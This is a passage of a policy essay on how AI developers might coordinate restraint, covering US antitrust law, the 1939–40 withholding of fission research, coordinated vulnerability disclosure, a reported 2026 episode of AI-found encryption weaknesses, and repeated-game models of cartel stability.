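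The department could still change its position after issuing a favourable letter, and the letter would not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the European Commission. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive, so a letter would have some value in a case like the subscribers'. The department also publishes these letters, so it would be hard to obtain one for a secret agreement.

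The two agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity applies to more companies but covers fewer subjects. In it, the agencies advise that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This supports sharing information about a vulnerability but does not settle whether developers may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Woodward said the administration was considering updating the statement to address AI. In 2015 Congress passed a temporary law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged technical signs of an attack, but not when they fixed prices or divided markets.

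The agencies have had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew the set from 2000. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they began an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and that the comment period closed in May. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on the update in July. They do not appear to have published new guidelines or a revised cybersecurity statement by early December. The old guidelines had safety zones, within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One group, ICLE, has recommended a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That would probably not help the leading AI developers if they all took part.

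The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers limited protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Developers could use the act for joint work on safeguards or tests, but it does not cover agreements about when to sell products that each company makes on its own. Since 2004 it has also protected organisations that set standards, though not the companies that take part in them. The planned standards authority might therefore qualify for this protection, but its three founders would not.

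Only legislation could fully protect a joint delay from private lawsuits. Congress has already created one procedure that might be adapted, in section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets companies make voluntary agreements at the government's request to meet a threat to national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they stay within the terms. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Delaying the release of AI models would be a new use, and the companies would still be exposed to European law. They would also need an administration willing to sponsor the agreement, but Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax".

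### Whether developers need an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials with very different views of enforcement have mostly been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

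Critics outside government suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would create a cartel and burden newer companies with costs that only established ones can afford. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have similar doubts. The problem would remain even if the companies were sincerely concerned about safety, because they could still profit from the restrictions.

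Those who want more certainty reply that companies will avoid useful cooperation if the penalty for a mistake is triple damages. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. The members of the Frontier Model Forum spent a year with lawyers before they signed an agreement just to share information. But three of them worked together on safety for several weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver, so the law has not deterred all cooperation. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

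In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of a panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, who wanted guidance, objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars officials from weighing safety against lost competition.

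That objection is a good one. Kanter and the others who see no need for an exemption are probably right that existing law can accommodate sharing vulnerabilities and common tests, but they are less convincing about a joint delay. If developers needed to delay together to prevent serious harm, current law would give them little assurance that the delay was legal. Opponents of an exemption can still argue that a regulator should require the delay, rather than companies making that decision for everyone.

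Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a second essay, published on 30 November, in which he asked Congress for five rules. They include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a way to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Such a law would bind companies that refused to cooperate, and developers could follow it without an agreement or an antitrust waiver.

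Until then, Anthropic can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law. It has postponed starting to train its next advanced model from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait at least four times as long.

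## Withholding research findings: nuclear fission in 1939–40 and cryptography in 2026

Competitors may also want to hold back a research finding. A finding can be harder to contain than a model, because it may fit on two pages and rival researchers are often close to the same result. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when they realised uranium might be used in a new kind of bomb, as did AI companies in late 2026, after they found weaknesses in encryption.

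### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. This process, nuclear fission, releases energy, but whether anyone could exploit it depended on how many new neutrons each split released, which nobody had yet measured. If there was more than one, those neutrons might split further atoms, releasing more neutrons in a chain reaction.

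Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who headed a leading French group in the field. Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and said that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they decided anything, but Joliot did not reply to the letter.

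By mid-March two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had found that fission does release extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publishing them. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had made the same discovery. Nobody had yet agreed to withhold such results, and they sent theirs to *Nature* on 8 March. The journal published them ten days later.

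Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled the French on 31 March, asking them to withhold further results. He also approached British physicists, who were willing to cooperate. The French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the American press already had news of related work in Washington. Szilard's side answered that the Washington work was harmless. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing now.

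He had several reasons for refusing. The cable that Szilard promised in February had not come, and the news from Washington suggested that the Americans could not keep their own colleagues quiet. His group could also lose credit for the discovery if someone else published first. The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Szilard could not assure him that another such letter would not appear.

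The Columbia groups then released their papers, which appeared on 15 April. A week later the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. Two days after that, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that the new physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in use. If the Paris and New York groups had withheld their results, the neutron count might have stayed out of print for some months, unless a German group had measured it first. Germany would still have known about fission, because Hahn had discovered it there.

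### The 1940 arrangement with the journals

Physicists kept publishing fairly freely for another year, although a few voluntarily withheld papers. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and the British protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a committee under the National Research Council to review sensitive papers before publication.

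A journal editor could send a paper on fission to Breit's committee, which advised whether it was safe to print. If the committee advised against printing, the editor asked the author to wait, and the journal kept the paper and recorded the date it had arrived. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new element that would split easily. He held it back, and the *Physical Review* published it in 1946 with its original date.

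The arrangement was voluntary, and the Smyth Report credits American scientists with complete cooperation. It had several advantages over Szilard's earlier one. A handful of editors were easier to organise than dozens of laboratories, and authors who waited could still prove that they had been first. Most importantly, Europe was at war and Joliot's group had stopped publishing. There were also soon fewer papers to withhold, because most of the physicists who might have submitted them went into war work.

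Withholding findings may have misled the German nuclear project. In 1940 physicists at Columbia found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Szilard insisted, against Fermi's wishes, on keeping the result secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got a figure that seemed to rule graphite out, probably because his samples were impure, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Publishing the Columbia result might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since German officials also thought that purifying graphite would cost too much.

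But the halt in publication itself gave information away. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from the journals alone that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

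### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Szilard could not say when physicists would be able to publish again, because nobody could change the property of uranium that made their research dangerous. Security researchers can usually say when they will publish a flaw in a program, because the flaw can be fixed. They tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

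Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. She reports it privately to the browser's maker and sets a date for publishing the details. The maker writes a fix and sends it to users, then she publishes and gets the credit. If the maker does nothing, she may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90, and if the maker issues a fix in that time, it waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Its limit falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

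Competitors can also cooperate to withhold a finding. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers met in secret that March and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk in August, but one of them guessed most of the flaw on 21 July, and a firm that knew the details then briefly posted them. The suppliers had kept the flaw secret for months, but it became public thirteen days after outsiders learned that there was something to find.

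A promise to wait ninety days before publishing is much easier to keep than an open-ended promise not to release a model. The researcher gives up only ninety days of publicity, and most users will have a repair by the end of the wait. A developer that holds back a model indefinitely keeps losing sales, and the model may be nearly as dangerous after a year as at the start.

A short deadline also leaves less time for someone else to make the same discovery. If there is a 5% chance each month that another researcher will find a given flaw, the flaw has about an 86% chance of staying secret for three months and less than a 5% chance of staying secret for five years. The monthly figure is invented, but any constant risk compounds in the same way.

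This matters for cryptography because its flaws take a long time to fix. If a cipher itself is weak, no single company can fix it. Everyone who uses it has to replace it, including owners of hardware they cannot update. A ninety-day deadline would expire long before they had finished, and a deadline of several years would rely on nobody else finding the weakness.

AI models may make independent discovery more likely. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken small test versions of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route. Anthropic could publish safely because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. According to CyberScoop, the company also asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system that was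 in use, and said it hoped to start a conversation about this.

### The events of 30 November to 4 December

That question became urgent four months later. Most encrypted traffic relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, although nobody is known to have built one. NIST, the US standards institute, has therefore published "post-quantum" standards meant to resist such machines. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

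| Date in 2026 | Event | Status by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| November | The National Security Agency (NSA) asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Late November | Rumours spread that AI has broken RSA | No evidence for the claim |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers on lattices | Confirmed |
| 2 December | The NSA announces that AI companies have disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use | Confirmed, without details |
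| 2 December | The NSA and two other agencies say there is no immediate and widespread threat | Confirmed |
| 2 December, late evening | Eight companies urge a faster move to post-quantum standards | Confirmed |
| 3 December | Newspapers attribute the undisclosed findings to OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Undated | The companies agree with each other to withhold the findings | Unknown |

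Anthropic's papers were the least alarming part of the episode. One describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA and becomes faster than earlier methods once keys are long enough. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that this happens only at key sizes far beyond those in use, and that the algorithm is dramatically slower at real ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which nearly two dozen cryptographers had set up that weekend in response to the rumours, called the computation needed "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group still expected others to improve the attack soon. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

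The NSA's notice two days later was about a discovery not covered in Anthropic's papers. DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement* quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had come forward "to responsibly disclose recent discoveries" affecting systems currently in use, and that these added to a "significant threat". According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an unnamed US official confirmed that the discovery was a different one but would not name the companies involved.

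The same day, the NSA joined the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a calmer statement. The three agencies had consulted the companies and judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true. The first was for operators of military and intelligence systems, who may need to keep secrets for decades and so would worry even about a weakness that is years from practical use. But neither statement included this explanation, and readers saw the NSA describe the same findings in two quite different tones.

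Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) gives the full text. In two sentences, the companies say that they support the government's guidance and are helping others to follow it. They do not mention any discovery or any promise to keep one secret. Elon Musk said that SpaceX had missed the request to sign.

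### Whether the companies agreed to withhold anything

Press reports point to a government request. A Reuters story in The Standard (2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws, and the *New York Times* as reporting that the NSA was trying to slow the two companies' cryptography research and have them coordinate any further work with the agency. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, only a small, separate team was to continue, and OpenAI had reportedly closed off its cryptography research internally before the request. Neither company nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this by 4 December.

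If these reports are right, the two companies may never have needed to agree with each other. Each could have told the government what it had found and kept quiet at the government's request, or because publishing a working attack would be reckless. The other six signatories probably had little to withhold. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that officials had briefed the six and that they were asking for more detail. The joint statement shows that eight companies, several of them rivals, could agree on a public message within hours, but not that they agreed to withhold findings.

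Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not give all the details "yet", and later that there was time "before any potential techniques are released". His remarks are the best hint of what might follow, and they sound like coordinated disclosure, with publication after the repair. Nobody has announced a deadline, and the repair is a change of encryption across the whole internet. Officials in the United States and elsewhere have been aiming for 2031, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Withholding the techniques until then would be closer to an open-ended restriction than to Project Zero's ninety days.

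### What partial secrecy cost

Outsiders began guessing well before the NSA's notice. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes employees' vague social media posts and researchers' claims to have seen the results. Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the version that protects online banking. According to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours. A company that gains from hints about a secret has little incentive to stop its staff from dropping them, although there is no sign that Anthropic encouraged its staff to do so.

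Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft of Anthropic's papers, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. His complaint is fair, because once the rumours spread, Anthropic could have denied that it had broken RSA without revealing anything about lattices. The NSA could not so easily have denied rumours about its own notice, because each system it ruled out would have narrowed the search for the real weakness.

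The official warnings set off more guessing. Prince told one questioner to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*), but the *Financial Times* reported that the flaws did not affect RSA. Prince deleted at least one of his more alarming posts. Bitcoin fell to its lowest level in two years on 3 December, and shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13%. Cryptocurrency investors had been nervous since the earlier rumours, so the official warnings may not explain all of Bitcoin's fall.

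The NSA's advice also hinted at what was being withheld, much as the absence of fission papers from journals did in 1942. It told operators to adopt standards that include lattice-based ones. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter reasoned that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves. He also suggested that the NSA might just be worried about Anthropic's lattice result, but the unnamed official's account contradicts this. An attacker who drew Carter's first conclusion would know roughly where to look.

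Since 2025, Project Zero has issued a partial warning about a week after reporting a flaw. It names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The NSA named neither an algorithm nor a date. Naming the algorithm would have reassured users of the others, but it would also have shown attackers which one to target with their own models, and only a few algorithms are widely used.

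### The case for warning anyway

The agency still had good reasons to speak. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a message sent today under a weak cipher may eventually be read even if nobody can break the cipher for ten years. Organisations that delay also keep buying equipment with the old methods built in. The NSA warned that some of this hardware would need costly replacement, and a buyer who hears the warning this year can avoid buying more of it.

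Users could act on the advice without the details because the post-quantum standards already existed. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Cloudflare brought its target forward to 2027, according to Cornelißen. If the government had said nothing, fewer organisations would have had a reason to hurry, and the rumours would have continued anyway.

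Secrecy might also have failed through theft. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that any code-breaking algorithms the laboratories discover could be stolen. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that security assessments put the two companies at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, a hostile state might obtain the findings before the public did, and only those who had acted on the warning would have some protection.

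The reported request to pause research is harder to defend than the warning. A pause would slow the discovery of new attacks at two companies, but two teams using different companies' models had already broken HAWK, and researchers elsewhere would have no reason to stop. It could also leave the replacements less thoroughly tested. Anthropic's lattice papers lowered the company's long-term confidence in the structure on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely, which is useful to know before the whole internet depends on them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wanted AI laboratories to work more closely with outside cryptographers. A small team that answers to the NSA could still find such weaknesses, but the people choosing new standards would learn of them only if the agency decided to tell them.

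## Incentives and enforcement among states and among firms

A government that refuses to sell a reactor gives up income, and so does a developer that withholds a model. Both would find this easier if they knew their competitors were doing the same. If no outside body compels them, each has to keep deciding that restraint is worth the lost income. Economists study such problems as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to what the others did. They developed the theory largely to explain how rival companies keep prices high without an enforceable contract, but it also applies to other kinds of mutual restraint.

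### When restraint pays

Suppose developers A and B have promised each other not to sell a model that can break into company networks. While both keep the promise, A earns r a month from its other products. If A secretly sells the model, it earns a larger amount, d, each month until B finds out T months later. B then starts selling its own model, the agreement collapses, and A earns p a month from then on, which is less than r. Cheating therefore raises A's earnings for the first T months and lowers them afterward.

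A's choice also depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar due next month, so a patient company has a δ close to 1. If A always keeps its promise, its income is worth r/(1 − δ) today. If it cheats, its income before discovery is worth d(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), and its income afterwards is worth δ^T × p/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as cheating when

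δ^T ≥ (d − r)/(d − p)

The right-hand side compares A's monthly gain from cheating with the drop in its income once B finds out. The left-hand side shrinks as the detection lag grows, because a later loss matters less today.

In an invented example, d is 10, r is 6 and p is 2, in millions of dollars a month. The right-hand side is then 4/8, or one half. If δ is 0.97, the left-hand side falls to one half after about 23 months, so A will keep its promise if B would catch a breach sooner than that.

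*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold for two companies that share a market at a high price. It also shows that restraint is easier in small groups, because in a larger group each member has a smaller share to protect and a cheat can take customers from more competitors. With n equal companies, the right-hand side in the report's model becomes 1 − 1/n. At a δ of 0.97, five companies could tolerate a lag of only about seven months.

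Outsiders make a bigger difference. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance each month that an outsider releases an equally capable model, which makes restraint pointless. That means an average of six months before such a release, which is within AISI's estimate that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. A must then discount future income for this risk as well as for the wait, so δ(1 − 1/6), or about 0.81, replaces δ. The tolerable lag falls from 23 months to about three. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same adjustment for an outside innovator that could drive the existing companies out of business.

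The table shows how other changes would affect the invented example, to the nearest month.

| Change to the example | Longest lag A would tolerate |
|---|---|
| None | 23 months |
| Cheating earns 14 a month instead of 10 | 13 months |
| A earns 4 a month after the collapse instead of 2 | 13 months |
| One-in-24 monthly chance of an outsider | 9 months |
| One-in-six monthly chance of an outsider | 3 months |
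| The same chance, with all income growing 3% a month | 4 months |
| The same chance, with a fine of 30 on discovery | 15 months |

Growth does little to make A keep its promise if an outsider might arrive. At 3% a month, it adds less than a month to how long B could take to catch a violation and still deter A. Without an outsider, the same growth would almost cancel A's impatience, and A would keep its promise even if B took decades to catch it. The fine helps far more, because A would have to pay it even if an outsider had arrived before B caught the violation.

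These results assume that monthly earnings are otherwise constant, that both developers know them, that B always discovers cheating after exactly T months, and that the agreement never recovers. They also assume that once an outsider arrives, A earns the same whether or not it has cheated. When the condition holds, restraint can last but is not guaranteed, because A and B will probably both cheat if each expects the other to.

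In practice, A cannot be sure that B has broken the agreement. If A's customers for security work stop calling, B may be secretly supplying them, or they may need less help. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that companies in this position have to punish each other anyway, since a cheat could otherwise always blame weak demand. The companies keep the price war as short as they can and then raise prices again. But a developer that published its model's weights in retaliation could not withdraw them if its suspicion turned out to be wrong.

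The temptation to break an agreement is strongest when demand is temporarily high. After a major cyberattack, for example, every bank might want the most capable security tool at once. A very large contract has a similar effect. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion, because each contract was then worth more and competitors had to wait longer to retaliate. A developer offered a large government contract for a model it had promised to withhold would be similarly tempted.

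### Who gains from holding back

Cartel members gain directly from restraint because scarcity raises the price, but developers who agree to restrict a sensitive model may not gain at all. If three developers withhold a model that could shut down hospitals, the hospitals and their patients get most of the benefit, while the developers lose the sales.

Repetition can sustain the agreement only if r is more than p, meaning that each developer earns more when all of them hold back than when all of them release. Suppose A, B and C would each earn 9 a month by selling the model openly, but the resulting attacks would cost each of them 7 in lawsuits and lost customers. Each would be left with 2, less than the 6 it would earn if all of them held back. If most victims could not sue, the attacks might cost each developer only 2. Each would then be left with 7 and would prefer the agreement to collapse,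 so detecting violations faster would not deter them.

The law can change developers' incentives by making them pay for more of the damage they cause. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why this is difficult in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Some harms are so diffuse that a court could hardly hold one company responsible. Others could exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, leaving the company little reason to worry about the excess.

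Developers can also profit from restricting a model's release if a few vetted customers will pay a high price for exclusive access. An agreement that survives for this reason works as a cartel, regardless of what its members intended.

A government receives more of the benefit of restraint than the exporter does, because it is responsible for people whom the buyer might threaten. It also loses less, since it gets taxes and jobs from the sale but not the profit. How it weighs the benefit against the loss depends heavily on the buyer. CoCom's members all feared the Soviet Union, whereas West Germany had less to fear from Brazil and stood to lose a large reactor order.

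Companies do not care only about profit, since their employees and executives often care about how their products affect other people. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, mostly assume otherwise in order to analyse a bad case, but say they do not find the assumption plausible. They also warn that it can be self-fulfilling, because managers who believe a rival will sell anything profitable have less reason to hold back themselves.

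### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues start with a game that two developers play only once. Each can cooperate by developing its system responsibly, or defect by cutting corners to finish sooner. Each bases its choice on how much it values each outcome and how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that favor cooperation. A developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same (high trust) and if both gain a lot when they cooperate (shared upside). It also helps if a developer loses little by cooperating alone (low exposure), if it gains little by defecting alone (low advantage), and if both suffer when both defect (shared downside).

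The factors do not work equally well in every situation. Suppose A and B decide only once whether to release, with the same numbers as before. Each earns 6 if both hold back and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. Trust does not help here, because A does better by releasing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

Now suppose that fines or lost customers cut the earnings of a developer that releases alone from 10 to 5. Developer A would then prefer to hold back if B does, and would hold back if it thought B was at least 50% likely to. If a common fund also raised the earnings of a developer that held back alone from 1 to 1.5, A would need to think B only one-third likely to hold back. Trust matters only once cheating has become less attractive. Repeated dealings can also make it less attractive, because a developer that cheats risks losing future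 income.

The same factors help explain why a close race is dangerous. When A and B are nearly level, a small shortcut could put either ahead, so each has more to gain by cheating and less reason to trust the other. A promise to pause only if named competitors also pause would reduce each developer's risk of falling behind by pausing alone, but it would not reduce what a developer could gain by cheating.

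Ivaldi and colleagues find that a company with lower costs or a better product gains more by cheating and has less to fear from weaker competitors. A cartel can keep such a company from cheating by giving it a larger share of the market. AI developers could not divide the market that way without breaking antitrust law, so a club of developers might have trouble keeping a member that was far ahead.

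Very fast progress would also weaken cooperation. If one new system could give its developer an irreversible lead, the others would have no later chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues note that responsible development would then look more like a game played only once. This concern has become more serious as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

However, being first may matter less than developers think. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some scholars think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If that is true of AI, a developer loses less than it fears by delaying a release, and correcting its mistaken belief would make cooperation easier.

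The game also reduces a developer's choice to cooperating or defecting. In practice, a developer can invest more or less in safety, and it may cut corners without realising it. Competitors may also disagree about whether it has kept its word. If A promised to restrict its model to "trusted defenders" and then accepted 5,000 of them, B might think A had cheated while A believed it had not.

### How members can punish each other

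Ivaldi and colleagues write that retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater loses enough from it and the other members are willing to carry it out once someone has cheated.

Governments can punish each other without giving a dangerous buyer the restricted good. They can impose sanctions, cut aid, or withhold something else the other government needs, such as the enriched uranium that the United States supplied to France. They can also use domestic law against their own exporters, as Japan and Norway did after the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale.

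These powers are less useful against an important ally or a powerful state. A government that could punish another member may still decide that doing so would harm its own interests too much, as the United States did when its CoCom allies evaded the rules.

If one developer breaks the agreement, the most obvious way for another to retaliate is to release its own model too, which adds to the harm the agreement exists to prevent. A price war in a cartel hurts the members but helps their customers, whereas retaliating by releasing dangerous models would hurt the public as well as the developers.

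If developer C breaks the agreement and developer A retaliates by releasing its own model, the added harm depends on what C did. If C has published the weights of an equivalent model, anyone can already use it, so A's release would add little danger and might take some of C's business. If C has secretly sold access to ten customers, a general release by A would do far more damage than C did. A might instead offer its model to the same ten customers, if it knew who they were. A's threat to retaliate is also less credible to C the more A cares about preventing harm.

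Developers could punish a member that breaks the agreement by withholding information from it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already warn each other about jailbreaks, so they could stop warning that member. But its model would then stay vulnerable for longer, and attackers might exploit it. Excluding the member from joint research or shared computing credits would be safer, although a rich developer might not miss them much.

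An expelled member loses only the benefits of membership and is then free to release whatever it likes. The threat of expulsion would be stronger if those benefits were hard to get elsewhere, but a competitor that the members jointly cut off might sue them under antitrust law.

Customers could do more damage by leaving. A bank might drop a developer that broke a public promise, especially if the bank worried that the developer would break others. But a customer who wants an unfiltered model has a reason to switch to a developer that breaks the agreement. Many of the people at risk are not customers, and ordinary buyers know little about model safety, so they may never notice a problem. The US government could attach safety conditions to its AI contracts, much as it used research grants to enforce DNA screening.

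Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing harm if they would have to pay for it. They could charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer ignores the club's guidelines. This depends on liability law, since an insurer has no reason to worry about damage its client cannot be sued for.

Investors are less reliable. An investor with shares in several developers might oppose a reckless release that could bring regulation on all of them, while one with shares only in the developer making the release might welcome the extra revenue. Investors can also be too easy to satisfy. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that some socially responsible funds reward companies just for adopting an industry's standards. A developer could earn that reward by joining an agreement and then doing little to comply with it.

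Auditors usually cannot punish a cheat, but they can help by shortening the detection lag. That alone may sustain restraint if a cheat has enough to lose. The example suggests that if an outsider could arrive at any time, auditors would have to find a breach within about three months. They would also have to tell the other members, which the White House Accord does not require.

A legal penalty avoids several of these difficulties. In the hypothetical example, a fine equal to three months of a cheat's earnings raised the tolerable lag from 3 months to 15. The other members would not have to release anything to punish a cheat, and the penalty would not weaken when an outsider caught up. But it requires a law and somebody to enforce it, so the agreement would no longer depend on its members alone.

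### How long cartels last

The history of cartels offers evidence, which the theory cannot, of how often restraint lasts in practice. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels, including legal ones and ones prosecuted by antitrust authorities. The average lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies, but many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. A price-fixing agreement on aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer would not cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

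More recent evidence from Brazil is similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that the country's competition authority punished up to 2022 and reports that they lasted four years on average. About a fifth lasted less than three months, and the longest lasted around twenty years.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels failed most often because of new competitors and disagreements among members about how to adjust their deal, rather than because of cheating. High prices attracted outsiders, and the danger grew the longer a cartel lasted. Changes in demand or technology forced members to renegotiate how much each would sell. Developers who agreed to withhold models would face both problems. An outsider could serve the customers who wanted a withheld model, and the members would have to decide again what to withhold with each new generation of models.

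Successful cartels also preferred monitoring their members to punishing them. Members set up joint sales agencies or reported their sales to one another or to a third party. Cartels in industries with many companies almost always relied on a trade association.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They estimated how a cartel's features affected its chance of ending in a given year, and separated cartels that broke up on their own from those that the authorities ended. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate a member that sold less than its share, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to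 punish are not stable cartels".

The link between retaliation and cartel failure suggests that developers should put more effort into monitoring and into agreeing beforehand how to share losses. It does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. For example, if only one developer's model crosses a threshold, the others could help pay for the safety work that would let it release the model. Such payments would need careful legal advice, because they might look like paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

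The same study found that changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on the stability of cartels. But cartels were less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, because such a company cannot wait for future profits. A developer running out of money may therefore be the member most likely to cheat, even if it joined in good faith.

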